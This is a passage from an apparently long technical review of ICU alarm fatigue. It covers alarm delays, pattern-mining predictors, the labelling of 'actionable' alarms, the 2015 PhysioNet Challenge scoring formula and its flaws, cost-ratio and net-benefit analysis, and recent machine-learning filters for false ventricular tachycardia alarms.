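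| Alarm | Number | Action for the patient | Action on equipment | Ignored | Nobody qualified came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (ventilator) | 247 | 7.7% | 3.6% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| Oxygen saturation | 188 | 1.1% | 3.7% | 32.4% | 62.8% |
| Infusion pump | 147 | 0.0% | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Heart rate and rhythm | 134 | 3.7% | 5.2% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| All alarms | 1,214 | 5.3% | 17.8% | 40.7% | 36.2% |

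Half of the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. A 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the ignored and ineffective ones, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. Routine care caused many of the others. If the system had also recognised when staff were suctioning, washing or repositioning a patient, the number of ignored and ineffective alarms would have fallen from 934 to 274.

These figures are calculated from recorded durations, since nobody changed the monitors. The 67% also covers only alarms that got no response, some of which may have needed one. If a patient's oxygen fell for 15 seconds while the nurse was busy in another room, the alarm would count as ineffective, and its removal would count as a benefit of the delay. Only about 64 of the 1,214 alarms led to any action for the patient, too few to show that a delay is safe for the rare alarms that matter most.

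A delay makes true alarms sound later. Stieglis and colleagues found a 6% relative loss of survival per minute for ventricular fibrillation. At that rate, 19 seconds would remove about 2% of the patient's original chance of survival. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a commentary on the Utah study, thought that a delay might be safe if alarms for crises such as asystole or stopped breathing still sounded at once. For most other alarms, 19 seconds is short compared with the minutes that staff often take to respond.

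A plain timer can miss repeated short drops in oxygen saturation. If a patient's saturation falls below the limit for 15 seconds, recovers for two and falls again, a 19-second timer restarts each time. If this pattern continues, the alarm could stay silent for an hour even though the patient spends most of it below the limit. Designers can avoid this by counting the total time below the limit over several minutes.

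The delay can also depend on how bad the measurement is. According to van de Ruit's *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit* (2025), the Dräger monitors at Erasmus MC's Sophia Children's Hospital in Rotterdam normally wait ten seconds before sounding a low-oxygen alarm but sound at once below 80%. For *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays* (2017), Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues searched recordings from operations for alarm patterns with adaptive delays in mind. A standard for heart monitors caps the total delay of a heart-rate alarm at ten seconds, which would rule out Görges's 19-second delay, and the general alarm standard requires manufacturers to disclose delays.

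Using recordings from 63 children, van de Ruit estimated that delaying oxygen alarms by two more seconds would prevent over 20% of them, and that lowering the oxygen limit by 2% would prevent about half of the low-oxygen alarms. Two nurses found either change acceptable for stable children whom staff knew well, but thought it would increase the risk of missing something important in children who were acutely ill or unfamiliar to staff.

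### When useless alarms add up

Most of the alarms these measures remove are not false. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, removing artefacts (faulty measurements) reduced the median number of alerts only from 74 to 67 per patient per day. Further filters that required a deviation to be severe or long enough reduced it to 5. A perfect detector of false alarms would therefore have left these home patients with most of their alerts, though the proportions may differ in intensive care.

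It is tempting to treat the true but minor alarms as noise. Researchers led by Xiao Hu tested the opposite idea, that ordinary alarms can carry a warning in combination even when each is useless alone. Suppose low-oxygen alarms occur in 60% of the hours before a cardiac arrest and 50% of ordinary hours, and fast-heart alarms in 50% and 40%. Neither tells a nurse much. But if both occur together in 40% of the hours before an arrest and only 5% of ordinary hours, the pair is eight times as common before an arrest. (These numbers are invented.)

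*An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* describes the two steps of SuperAlarm, the researchers' method for finding such combinations. A program first lists groups of alarms that often occur together in a time window before the event, then discards any group that is also common among control patients. Hu, Sapo and colleagues (2012), in *Predictive combinations of monitor alarms preceding in-hospital code blue events*, applied the method to 223 patients who had a code blue (the hospital's emergency call for an arrest) and 1,768 who did not. On separate test data, the combinations predicted 66.7% to 90.9% of the code blues an hour ahead, depending on how many false predictions the user would tolerate. False predictions in control patients amounted to 2.2% to 11.2% of the ordinary alarms. On a unit with 187 alarms per bed per day, that would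 mean 4 to 21 false predictions per bed per day, so staff could grow tired of these as well.

Later work added laboratory results and the order in which combinations appeared. *Is the Sequence of SuperAlarm Triggers More Predictive* used data from 254 patients with a code blue and 2,213 controls. Twelve-hour sequences of combinations identified 93.3% of the code blues two hours ahead, with 87% fewer alarms, and clinicians would examine about three patients for each one detected. Sequences of raw alarms identified 73.3% with the same reduction. A review, *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, notes that one version also worked well at another institution, and that a neural network given the raw alarms did about as well as the mined patterns.

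All these tests used stored data, and about one patient in ten had a code blue, far more than on most wards. Where arrests are rarer, staff would have to examine more patients for each real arrest. A prediction can also save patients only if staff can do something useful in the extra hour or two.

*Enhancing Clinical Decision-Making in Pediatric Monitoring* studied alarm patterns in the eight hours before critical illness among 774 children in Malawi. The same measurements produced 3.9 million threshold alarms under one set of age-based alarm limits and 2.0 million under another. A pattern learned under the first set might not exist under the second, so a hospital that changes its limits may have to retrain any model that uses its alarms as input.

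How much warning a hospital loses depends on how it removes an alarm. If software silences the alarm but logs the condition, another program can still use the log to detect a pattern. If the hospital widens the alarm limit, the same reading no longer counts as an alarm condition, and only a program that uses the measurements can detect the pattern. In both cases, a nurse who would have noticed the fourth minor alarm in an hour hears nothing. A filter that evaluates each alarm separately could correctly silence all four, because none needed a response on its own, and still hide the fact that the patient was getting worse.

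### Predicting which alarms need action

The Rotterdam thesis aimed to use machine learning to separate actionable alarms from the rest. The hospital plans to move its paediatric intensive care unit from shared wards to single rooms, where nurses will carry handheld devices, and a model could sit between the monitor and the handheld. In the proposed design, the bedside monitor stays silent while the connection works and sounds again if confirmation from the handheld fails.

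The monitors had stored data from 2,582 children, but van de Ruit trained the models on only 26 of them. Each model classified an alarm as it began, using summaries of blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation from the preceding half a minute to five minutes. Under the labelling rules, a blood-pressure or oxygen alarm counted as actionable if staff changed a relevant drug, fluid or ventilator setting during the alarm or within 30 minutes after it. A breathing alarm counted if another alarm occurred within a minute of it. Alarms that missed the limit by less than 2% did not count, and the study excluded heart-rate alarms. By these rules, 13% of alarms were actionable.

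None of the models worked. With half a minute of data, the best one, a decision tree, recognised 48% of the actionable alarms and 51% of the others. Used as a filter, it would have silenced about 52% of the actionable alarms and 51% of the others, no better than silencing half of all alarms at random.

The two groups of alarms looked almost identical in the data. In the three minutes before an alarm, the median heart rate was 146 and the median oxygen saturation was 94% in both groups. A sample larger than 26 children might reveal a difference, but van de Ruit attributed much of the similarity to the labels.

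### Why "actionable" is a weaker label than "true"

Experts can usually check whether an alarm was true by looking at the stored waveforms. They may disagree about a noisy recording, but there is still a correct answer about, for example, whether the heart stopped. Whether an alarm needed a response depends on the patient's history, the treatment plan and what would have happened if nobody had come.

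Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms*, show how the meaning of "actionable" changes when researchers need to label alarms in bulk. Under the international standard, an alarm is actionable if an intervention is expected within a certain time to prevent or counteract deterioration. Their team at the Charité hospital in Berlin had 13.5 million intensive care alarms, too many to judge by hand, so it labelled them by what staff did rather than what they should have done, calling an alarm actionable if staff intervened within a time window.

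The records also miss much of what nurses do. The Berlin rules leave out examining the patient, changing a limit and repositioning a sensor, as well as treatments that staff document late or in free text. A nurse who hurries to the bed, checks the patient and decides to wait has responded to the alarm, but the rules label the alarm as needing no action. The rules also treat each alarm separately and ignore trends and patterns, which Hu's combinations depend on.

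Coincidence creates errors in the other direction. Suppose staff change a child's ventilator settings about once every four hours for reasons unrelated to alarms. Roughly 12% of alarms would then be followed by a change within 30 minutes by chance, close to the 13% that the Rotterdam rules labelled actionable. The real frequency of unrelated changes may be different, but a model cannot learn to predict such coincidences from the patient's heart rate.

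The most dangerous labelling error comes from alarm fatigue. If tired staff ignore an alarm they should have answered, the rules label it non-actionable, and a model trained on that label learns to silence similar alarms. A test that used the same kind of labels would count this as a success. Van de Ruit recommends having someone shadow nurses and record the judgement at the time, which is slow but avoids guessing from the records.

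The nurses she interviewed also had doubts, but there were only four, and only two discussed prediction, so their views may not be typical. They had little confidence in a model that would send only actionable alarms to their handhelds, because several minor alarms close together could be an early sign of trouble. They wanted to keep control, with a foot pedal to silence alarms during procedures, and they wanted time to get used to the handhelds before the move. A psychologist on the unit added that alarms can reassure parents that somebody is watching their child.

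Van de Ruit concluded that the unit should start by adjusting alarm limits and reviewing the settings regularly. For future models, she suggested a narrower target, such as drops in oxygen. She described earlier work in which Kalden and colleagues predicted which drops would become critical, so that a monitor could delay the milder alarm for the others. The monitor measures whether a drop is critical, so the label does not depend on who was at the bedside.

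### Learned software in live use

The closest thing to a live deployment is at Wellstar Kennestone, a hospital in Georgia, USA, whose cardiac intensive care unit began using CalmWave's software in December 2024. The software analyses monitor and medical-record data and recommends alarm limits for each patient, and clinicians decide whether to apply them. It does not silence individual alarms. Catalyst by Wellstar's *CalmWave’s pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms* reports that daily bedside alarms fell 47% in the first six weeks, from 1,635 to 873. The average patient's exposure to alarms fell from 25 hours per stay to 14.4.

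The page also reports that technical alarms fell by "over 50%", from 68 to 36 an hour, but that is a fall of 47%. Multiplied by 24, the hourly figures almost exactly match the daily totals for all bedside alarms, so this is probably the same result reported twice. The 58% in the title comes from an earlier test on stored data, as Catalyst by Wellstar's *CalmWave Advances Pilot After Demonstrating Potential To Improve Safety in Bedside Monitoring* shows, but CalmWave presents it as a reduction achieved in 30 days "during operations" with Wellstar.

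Wellstar says that nurses who applied the recommendations learned of deterioration up to 15 minutes earlier, but that is the best case. It reports no count of missed events, arrests or deaths, and no comparison unit. Wellstar has also invested in CalmWave. The fall in alarms may well be real, but the published figures can't show whether patients were safer.

Other hospitals are at an earlier stage. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes the Charité's INALO project, which aims to use AI to suggest alarm limits for individual patients or actions to take after an alarm. As of December 2026, no hospital appears to have published patient outcomes for a learned filter that silences individual bedside alarms in live intensive care.

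Outcome data do exist for software that adds alerts. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of a system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team when a model judged that a patient was deteriorating. Its introduction was associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more calls to the team. The association may have other causes, and the result doesn't carry over to silencing, because the ordinary alarms still sound when a model that adds alerts overlooks a patient.

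## The 2015 PhysioNet Challenge: one missed alarm counted as five false ones

Researchers lack patient outcomes from live use, so they judge alarm filters on stored recordings. Many still use the data or the scoring formula from the 2015 competition, which PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, ran with the conference Computing in Cardiology. In *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) report 215 entries from 38 teams.

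The scoring formula penalises a silenced true alarm less than five times as heavily as a false alarm that still sounded, although the organisers said the weighting was fivefold. The ratio is lower still for programs that perform badly.

### The alarms and their labels

The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the USA and Europe that used monitors from three manufacturers. The recording for each alarm covered the five minutes before it, with two ECG leads and at least one pulse signal. Teams received 750 labelled recordings. The organisers kept the other 500, from different patients, and ran the submitted programs on them.

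The table shows the hidden test set, with the results of the program that won the real-time event.

| Alarm | What should set it off | True | False | True alarms kept | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 4 seconds | 12 | 90 | 100% | 97% |
| Extreme bradycardia | Under 40 beats a minute for 5 beats | 26 | 38 | 100% | 72% |
| Extreme tachycardia | Over 140 beats a minute for 17 beats | 68 | 5 | 97% | 100% |
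| Ventricular tachycardia | 5 or more ventricular beats at over 100 a minute | 45 | 176 | 85% | 84% |
| Ventricular fibrillation or flutter | Quivering waveform for 4 seconds | 6 | 34 | 67% | 100% |
| All | | 157 | 343 | 92% | 88% |

The alarm types differ so much that one policy for all of them makes little sense. Of the 73 tachycardia alarms, 68 were true, so even a perfect filter could have removed only five. About half of all false alarms were for VT, and the winner also silenced more true alarms for VT than for any other type.

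Experts worked independently, using the waveforms to label each alarm as true, false or uncertain, or rejecting the recording as corrupt. They first saw the 15 seconds before the alarm and the 5 seconds after it, and could scroll further in both directions. The competition included an alarm only if at least two experts had reviewed it and at least two-thirds of them agreed on whether it was true or false.

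That rule gives fairly trustworthy labels, but it also removes the alarms that experts found hardest. A filter on a ward would have to handle those too, so the published results probably overstate how well the programs would perform there. On the other hand, the experts could see what happened after the alarm, unlike the real-time programs, so some of the programs' errors may have been unavoidable.

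The organisers also took no more than three alarms of each type from any patient. This kept any one patient from dominating the data, as one did in San Francisco, but it also means the test can't show what happens when the same bad electrode sets off dozens of alarms in one night.

### Checking the ECG against a pulse

The main idea behind many of the entries was several years old. A loose chest electrode corrupts the ECG but usually doesn't affect the pulse signal, so if the ECG goes flat while the pulse continues, the electrode is probably the cause.

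Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues (2008), in *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias*, tested this on 5,386 critical alarms from 447 patients with arterial lines. After each alarm, their program worked through three steps:

1. It took 17 seconds of the blood-pressure waveform, 13 from before the alarm and 4 from after it.
2. It found each pulse and compared its timing, steepness and height with normal limits. If too many pulses looked abnormal, the program treated the signal as unreliable and let the alarm sound. The asystole and bradycardia checks skipped this step, because missing pulses were exactly what they were looking for.
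3. It applied a test for the type of alarm. It silenced an asystole alarm if no gap between pulses was longer than three seconds. For a slow or fast heart rate, it compared the pulse rate with the monitor's limit. It silenced a VT alarm only if every pulse looked normal and even the shortest gap between pulses implied a rate below 80 a minute.

The program silenced 93.5% of the false asystole alarms and 81.0% of the false bradycardia alarms. It silenced no true alarms outside VT. For VT, it silenced 33.0% of the false alarms and 9.4% of the true ones.

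It silenced about 292 false VT alarms and 95 true ones, so roughly a quarter of the VT alarms it silenced were true. The missed-alarm rate for VT was 14.5% in the half of the data that the researchers used for tuning and 4.0% in the other half. Tuning normally makes results look better on the data used for it, so this gap probably reflects differences between the patients, and a third group might give a different rate.

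Aboukhalil and colleagues recommended leaving VT alarms alone. Their program would then have silenced 47% of all the false alarms in the data and none of the true ones. It would not have silenced any alarms for patients without an arterial line, who made up more than a third of the patients in their source database.

The Challenge recordings often had only a finger sensor, which movement disturbs more easily, so entrants put more work into judging signal quality. The winning program, which Plesinger, Klimes and colleagues (2015) describe in *False Alarms in Intensive Care Unit Monitors*, examined the 14 seconds before each alarm. It marked stretches of each channel as invalid if they were out of range, full of high-frequency noise or stuck at the sensor's limit. It then searched each channel separately for heartbeats.

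If any one channel showed regular beats at a reasonable rate, with no invalid data, the program classified the alarm as false and ran no further tests. This test caught 35% of the false alarms in the training data. The program then applied a specific test for each rhythm to the remaining alarms. For asystole, for instance, it checked each channel for a heartbeat and combined the results in a weighted vote, with channels that had more invalid data counting less.

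Some designs relied on the pulse alone. *Reduction of False Critical ECG Alarms* (Zong, 2015) describes one from Philips that used recent pulses to derive an indicator for each of the five rhythms.

### Why the check fails for ventricular tachycardia

Whether a rhythm is VT depends on where the beats start, which a pulse can't show. A heart in VT may still pump, and at 110 beats a minute, each beat can produce an ordinary-looking pulse. In *False alarm reduction in critical care* (2016), an editorial on the competition, Clifford writes that VT was the hardest alarm type partly because the other signals look more normal at lower heart rates.

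Short runs add to the difficulty because five beats at 100 a minute take less than three seconds and barely change a pulse rate averaged over 15 seconds.

Weak beats can even make the pulse look slow. Li, Johnson and Mark note in *False arrhythmia alarm reduction in the intensive care unit* (2017) that the height of the blood-pressure wave generally falls during VT. If the program misses some of the smaller waves, it counts fewer pulses than there are heartbeats. That may be how 95 true VT alarms got past Aboukhalil's strict test, although wrong labels could explain some of them.

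The program therefore has to examine the shape of each beat on the ECG. *Detection of false arrhythmia alarms* sorts individual beats into normal and ventricular ones. Plesinger's program looked for three ventricular beats in a row at more than 95 a minute, detecting them by their low-frequency energy, which is usually higher than that of normal ones. Fallet, Yazdani and Vesin (2015), in *A Multimodal Approach to Reduce False Arrhythmia Alarms*, measured how closely the whole ECG resembled a single smooth wave, as it tends to when the QRS complexes widen.

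But the shape of the ECG comes from the same electrodes that may have caused the false alarm, as in the San Francisco recording of possible toothbrushing. The Challenge programs had two ECG leads, and if both were noisy, a program had only an unreliable ECG and a pulse signal that couldn't show whether the alarm was true.

Li and colleagues tried to make the winning method safer. In their version, a VT alarm sounded if any one channel showed VT. On the public recordings it still silenced 18% of the true VT alarms, about the same as the original method. A more cautious rule for combining the channels doesn't help when none of them shows VT.

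### Twelve missed alarms, or one

The winner's 92% and 88% mean that it silenced 12 of 157 true alarms and left 42 of 343 false alarms sounding, the only whole numbers that match its published score of 81.39. The runner-up, by Kalidas and Tamil, silenced 10 true alarms and left 61 false ones sounding, for a score of 79.44.

In a second event, programs also received the 30 seconds of data after the alarm. Fallet and colleagues' program won, keeping 99% of true alarms and silencing 80% of false ones. This event used only 250 of the 500 test recordings, and the published score is consistent with exactly one silenced true alarm out of about 85. With so few true alarms, the program's real missed-alarm rate could have been above 5%.

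The extra half-minute helped some programs much more than others. Fallet's program improved on both measures, having kept 94% of true alarms and silenced 77% of false ones in the real-time event. Plesinger's kept 95% of true alarms, up from 92%, and silenced the same share of false ones as before. A program by Hoog Antink and Leonhardt kept fewer true alarms with the extra data, 90% instead of 93%. Some of these differences may come from the smaller test set.

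Thirty seconds is also well over the ten-second limit that the heart-monitor standard then set for most of these alarms. Clifford suggested that the competition's results might prompt a rethink of that limit.

The best scores were also partly due to repeated use of the same hidden recordings. Each team could submit up to 15 entries and learned a little about the test set from every scored entry. The organisers then combined the 13 best programs by vote and reached 84.26, higher than any single entry. A vote of all 38 teams scored only 60.15. But the organisers had chosen the number 13 by looking at test results, and they warned that the score was not a fair measure of performance on new data.

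A later record score has a similar weakness. Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and first scored 79.89 on the hidden set. Their program kept only 74% of the true bradycardia alarms, so they replaced the forest for that alarm type with a simple rule about the slowest four beats. The score rose to 83.08, the highest published at the time. The new rule is sensible, but they wrote it after learning where the program had failed, so the second score is less convincing than the first.

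Their result for VT did not depend on that change. The program silenced 86% of the false VT alarms and 12% of the true ones, slightly better than the 2015 winner on both counts.

### What the score rewards

The organisers counted four outcomes. TP is the number of true alarms that the program let sound, TN the false alarms it silenced, FP the false alarms it let sound, and FN the true alarms it silenced. The score is

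S = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5FN)

which they multiplied by 100. A perfect program scores 100. Clifford and colleagues wanted the formula to treat missed life-threatening events "especially harshly", but they did not explain why they chose five.

The author calculated the following scores from the organisers' formula and counts; the organisers did not publish them. A program that silences nothing scores 157/500, or 31.4. One that silences everything correctly silences all 343 false alarms but also silences all 157 true ones, which are counted five times each, so it scores 343/(343 + 785), or 30.4. A monitor with no working rhythm alarms therefore scores almost as high as one with no filter.

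Silencing every alarm earns a higher Challenge score than silencing none whenever fewer than about 31% of the alarms are true. The test set of VTaC, a later public collection of VT alarms, has 137 true alarms and 345 false ones. Silencing everything scores 33.5 there, and silencing nothing scores 28.4. At the San Francisco hospital, where 11.2% of the rhythm alarms were true, silencing everything would score 61 and silencing nothing 11.

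This happens because the five appears only in the denominator. Write T for the total number of alarms, M for the true alarms silenced and F for the false alarms left sounding. The score becomes

S = (T − M − F) / (T + 4M)

and solving for F gives

F = T(1 − S) − (1 + 4S)M

So if a program silences one more true alarm, it must also silence 1 + 4S more false ones to keep the same score. That number is 5 only for a perfect program. It is 4.2 at a score of 80 (S = 0.8) and 2.2 at a score of 30. Silencing every alarm can therefore raise a low score. On VTaC, doing so removes 2.5 false alarms for each true one lost, which is more than the 2.2 needed at a score of 30.

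The flaw matters less among the top entries, since nobody would enter a program that silences everything. But the choice of weight can change their ranking. The runner-up silenced two fewer true alarms than the winner but let 19 more false ones sound. A hospital that considered one missed alarm worse than 9.5 false ones would have ranked the runner-up first.

The score can also lead designers away from their stated aims. Li and colleagues wrote that the missed-alarm rate "should arguably be exactly 0%". They tested several ways of finding heartbeats. With one of them, their program silenced 7 of 89 true VT alarms and let 131 false ones through, for a score of 55.0. The version they presented as improved scored 66.9, even though it silenced 16 true alarms, because it let only 54 false ones through.

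The formula has lasted because it lets researchers compare new programs with old ones. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* counts 20 publications from the Challenge alone. *VTaC* (2023), by Lehman, Moody and colleagues, uses the same score. So do Syed and Yasaei, and so does *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, a 2026 abstract that reports a score of 85.08.

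### From a cost ratio to a decision

A weight for missed alarms can also tell a program when to silence one. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, and let a missed alarm cost R times as much as a false alarm that sounds. If the program silences the alarm, the expected cost is p × R. If it lets the alarm sound, the expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. Silencing is cheaper when

pR < 1 − p

which means

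p < 1 / (1 + R)

The last column of the table shows how many alarms of a given kind experts would have to review, without finding a true one, to be 95% confident that p is below the limit.

| Cost of a miss, R | Silence only if p is below | Alarms to review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | about 17 |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

At R = 5, the program may silence an alarm that has a one-in-seven chance of being real. Few nurses would accept that for asystole. R = 1,000 looks much safer, but the whole Challenge test set contained only 343 false alarms, far too few to show that a program could meet that standard. A model's estimate of 0.1% can't replace that evidence, because models can be badly wrong about rare cases.

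The same limit applies to a batch of alarms: silencing them reduces the weighted total of errors only if the share that are true is below 1/(1 + R). About 25% of the VT alarms that Aboukhalil's program silenced were true, which is above the limit even at R = 5, the Challenge's nominal weight. At that weight, it was better to leave those alarms alone.

Designers can build R into the training. Fallet and colleagues set it to five for one step of their asystole check. Au-Yeung and colleagues instead tried different weights and kept whichever scored best on the training data. The chosen weights were only 1 to 1.4, so they appear to have hardly penalised misses.

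Those values are misleading on their own, because the researchers also set the program to treat true and false alarms as equally common. The training data had 253 false VT alarms and 90 true ones, so this setting gave each true alarm about 2.8 times the weight of a false one. Together, the two settings made a missed VT alarm count for roughly 3 to 4 false ones, close to the ratio implied by the score. For tachycardia, where nearly all alarms were true, the equal weighting had the opposite effect and made a missed alarm count for less than a false one.

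### Zero misses or a price for each

Many researchers hold that no reduction in false alarms justifies silencing a true one. Aboukhalil and colleagues wrote that for critical rhythm alarms, "non-zero TA [true alarm] suppression rates are unacceptable". When tuning their program, they first found the settings that silenced the fewest true alarms, then chose from these the one that silenced the most false alarms. Plesinger and colleagues also called it unacceptable to miss any life-threatening arrhythmia, though the program described in their paper silenced 12 true alarms.

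The zero-miss rule has advantages for designing a filter. Designers don't have to decide how many false alarms a missed cardiac arrest should count as. The rule also led Aboukhalil's team to leave VT out, which was sensible. A target for the average across all alarm types might have hidden the need to do so.

Zero missed alarms in a test is weak evidence that a program will miss none in use. Aboukhalil's program silenced none of 54 true asystole alarms and none of 64 true fibrillation alarms, but either result is compatible with an actual miss rate of about 5%. A small test is also easier to pass. A filter that silences 5% of true asystole alarms would have a 54% chance of silencing none of the 12 in the Challenge test set. A standard of zero misses therefore needs to specify how many true alarms the test must include.

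Aboukhalil and colleagues estimated that the monitors in their data raised no alarm for 200 to 300 real events, compared with 3,084 true alarms. That would mean the monitors missed 6% to 9% of events even without a filter. A hospital that accepts those losses but refuses a filter because it silences one true alarm in a thousand holds the filter to a stricter standard than the monitors, although refusing it does avoid adding to the danger.

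The most important objection is that false alarms may cause misses too. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015) reviewed the evidence on what makes clinicians respond in *Alarm system management*. They found little direct evidence that the total number of alarms affects response. The factor most often linked to response was informativeness, roughly the share of alarms that correctly signal what they are meant to signal. The Philadelphia nurses' quick responses to rare actionable alarms are a reason to be cautious about this objection.

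Au-Yeung and colleagues say it makes clinical sense to penalise a missed alarm more than a false one, but they don't claim that five is the right ratio. They write that finding the true ratio would often take a very long analysis of the risks to patients and of how false alarms desensitise staff, which they did not attempt. Clifford says the program that silenced 1% of true alarms "may be acceptable", though he calls this debatable.

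The zero-miss rule is the better choice for asystole and fibrillation, because a missed alarm can kill within minutes and a pulse check can already remove most false asystole alarms. For VT, the rule effectively bans filtering with the methods available at the time, which is defensible as long as nobody has measured the harm from false VT alarms.

### Where a ratio could come from

To estimate R, a hospital would need to measure both harms in the same unit. The harm of a missed alarm is the chance that the alarm needed a response, multiplied by what the patient loses when help comes late. The harm of a false alarm is mostly the chance that it makes staff miss or delay a later response, plus lost sleep and nursing time.

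By a rough estimate, five seems far too low when the harm is death. In San Francisco, 12 of 168 true VT alarms, or about 7%, were life-threatening. Suppose that silencing one of those 12 lowers the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points (an invented figure). Silencing a true VT alarm then causes 0.007 deaths on average. If R is 5, a false alarm counts as a fifth of that harm, so about 700 false alarms count as much as one death.

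The San Francisco units had about 11,250 false rhythm alarms that month, which would mean 16 deaths at R = 5. Only 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest that month, from any cause. R = 100 would mean 0.8 deaths a month, and R = 1,000 about one a year. If silencing an alarm lowered the patient's chance of survival by only one percentage point, because another alarm soon brought help, all of these figures would be a tenth as large. Even then, R = 5 would imply that false rhythm alarms caused more than one death a month in 77 beds.

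Better evidence on the harm of a missed alarm is starting to appear. *Ventricular tachycardia and in hospital mortality* (2023) studied 5,679 consecutive intensive care patients. After adjustment for other factors, patients with expert-confirmed VT were more likely to die in hospital within 30 days. Patients with a VT alarm from the bedside monitor were not, presumably because most such alarms were false. The study doesn't show how many patients with true VT a prompt response would have saved, and R depends on that number.

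Estimating the other half of the ratio requires a comparison of late responses with and without a filter, which is missing. It would have to cover each alarm type separately, because a missed asystole alarm and a missed six-beat run of VT can't be equally harmful.

Until then, a hospital can ask over what range of R a filter would be worth using. Medical statisticians call this net-benefit analysis, or decision-curve analysis. For n alarms, the net benefit is

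TP/n − (FP/n) × (1/R)

This measure counts the true alarms that sound and subtracts the false ones, each weighted relative to a true alarm. The table gives the result per 100 alarms for the real-time event.

| Program | True alarms silenced | False alarms left | R = 5 | R = 30 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 343 | 17.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Plesinger and colleagues | 12 | 42 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
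| Kalidas and Tamil | 10 | 61 | 27.0 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Au-Yeung and colleagues | 8 | 50 | 27.8 | 29.5 | 29.7 |

When a missed true alarm counts as five false ones (R = 5), every program is much better than no filter. The 2015 winner becomes worse than no filter when a miss counts as more than 25 false alarms. The threshold is 28 for the runner-up and 37 for Au-Yeung's program. At R = 100, leaving alarms unfiltered is better than using any of these programs.

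These limits assume that a false alarm does as much harm on a quiet ward as on a noisy one, and that the ward has the same mix of alarms as the test set. Where there are more false alarms for each true one, as in San Francisco, the same programs would remain worthwhile at a higher R. Extra data can also raise the limit. Fallet's program, which used 30 more seconds of data, would be worth using up to an R of about 130, before counting the harm of the delay. But that figure is based on a single silenced true alarm, and a second would have halved it.

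## Ventricular tachycardia alarms, 2023 to 2026: limiting the share of real alarms silenced

The hidden test set of the 2015 competition contained only 45 true VT alarms, too few to measure a small missed-alarm rate. VTaC, a public collection that Lehman and colleagues presented in 2023, contains 1,441 true VT alarms. The best models tested on it silence about 87% of false VT alarms and about 4% of true ones.

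In September 2026, Syed and Yasaei tried to guarantee a limit on wrongly silenced alarms before a filter goes into use. They partly succeeded. Their guarantee limits the share of silenced alarms that are real, but that share can stay low even when the filter silences many real alarms.

### Choosing and labelling the alarms

The recordings come from intensive care units in three US hospitals, which used monitors from three manufacturers between 2013 and 2022. Lehman and colleagues found 18,465 VT alarms in 2,376 recordings and randomly selected at most five from each recording, for a total of 5,742. An alarm counted as true if it met the competition's definition of VT.

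Two experts independently judged each alarm and disagreed on 21%. Discussion or a third vote settled about two-thirds of the disagreements. The researchers dropped the 392 alarms still in dispute and another 313 that the experts judged uncertain or unreadable, leaving 5,037 alarms, of which 28.6% were true. The dropped alarms, about one in eight of those reviewed, were probably the hardest to judge, as in the competition.

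Some of the false alarms occur even when the electrodes are working properly. In one example, the patient had atrial fibrillation, and the fast beats spread abnormally through the lower chambers, which widened the QRS complexes until they looked like VT. A pulse check would not have exposed the error because the heart really was beating fast.

About 91% of the recordings include a finger sensor, but only 36% include an arterial line. The researchers set aside 482 alarms for testing, 137 of them true. In 2026, Lehman and colleagues added thousands of unlabelled recordings and published each expert's verdicts, so developers can check whether their models fail on the alarms the experts disagreed on.

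### How well current models do

Plesinger's winning program from 2015 scored 67.3 on the VTaC test alarms under the competition's scoring formula. The best learned model in the original paper scored 80.1. It was a convolutional network, which learns to recognise short patterns in a waveform.

*SL-S4Wave* (Wu, Deep and colleagues, 2026) first trained a network on unlabelled recordings to give similar internal descriptions to neighbouring stretches of one recording, and to the raw and cleaned versions of the same stretch. It then trained the network on labelled alarms to tell true from false. The network scored 83.3 with ten seconds of data and 86.1 with thirty. The extra twenty seconds come from before the alarm, so using them causes no delay. They account for most of the improvement, because a version trained only on labelled alarms still scored 85.2 with thirty seconds.

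The physics-informed model from the 2026 abstract that reports a score of 85.08 used only ten seconds of data. For Syed and Yasaei's model, the table uses the threshold that gave the best Challenge score on their tuning data. Figures marked "about" are calculated from other published results.

| Model | Score | True alarms silenced | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesinger and colleagues, 2015 program | 67.3 | 5.8% | 63% |
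| Lehman and colleagues, convolutional network | 80.1 | 8.0% | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues, 10 seconds | 83.3 | 6.0% | 87% |
| Syed and Yasaei, before certification | 83.3 | 2.9% | 82% |
| Physics-informed model | 85.1 | 4.2% | about 87% |
| Wu and colleagues, 30 seconds | 86.1 | about 4% | about 87% |

The model with the fewest missed alarms does not have the highest score, because it let more false alarms sound. The ranking is also uncertain, because the scores of all the learned models in the table fall within the 95% interval that Syed and Yasaei calculated for their own score, 78.5 to 86.8. The physics-informed model silenced about six of the 137 true alarms, so one or two different decisions would noticeably change its missed-alarm rate.

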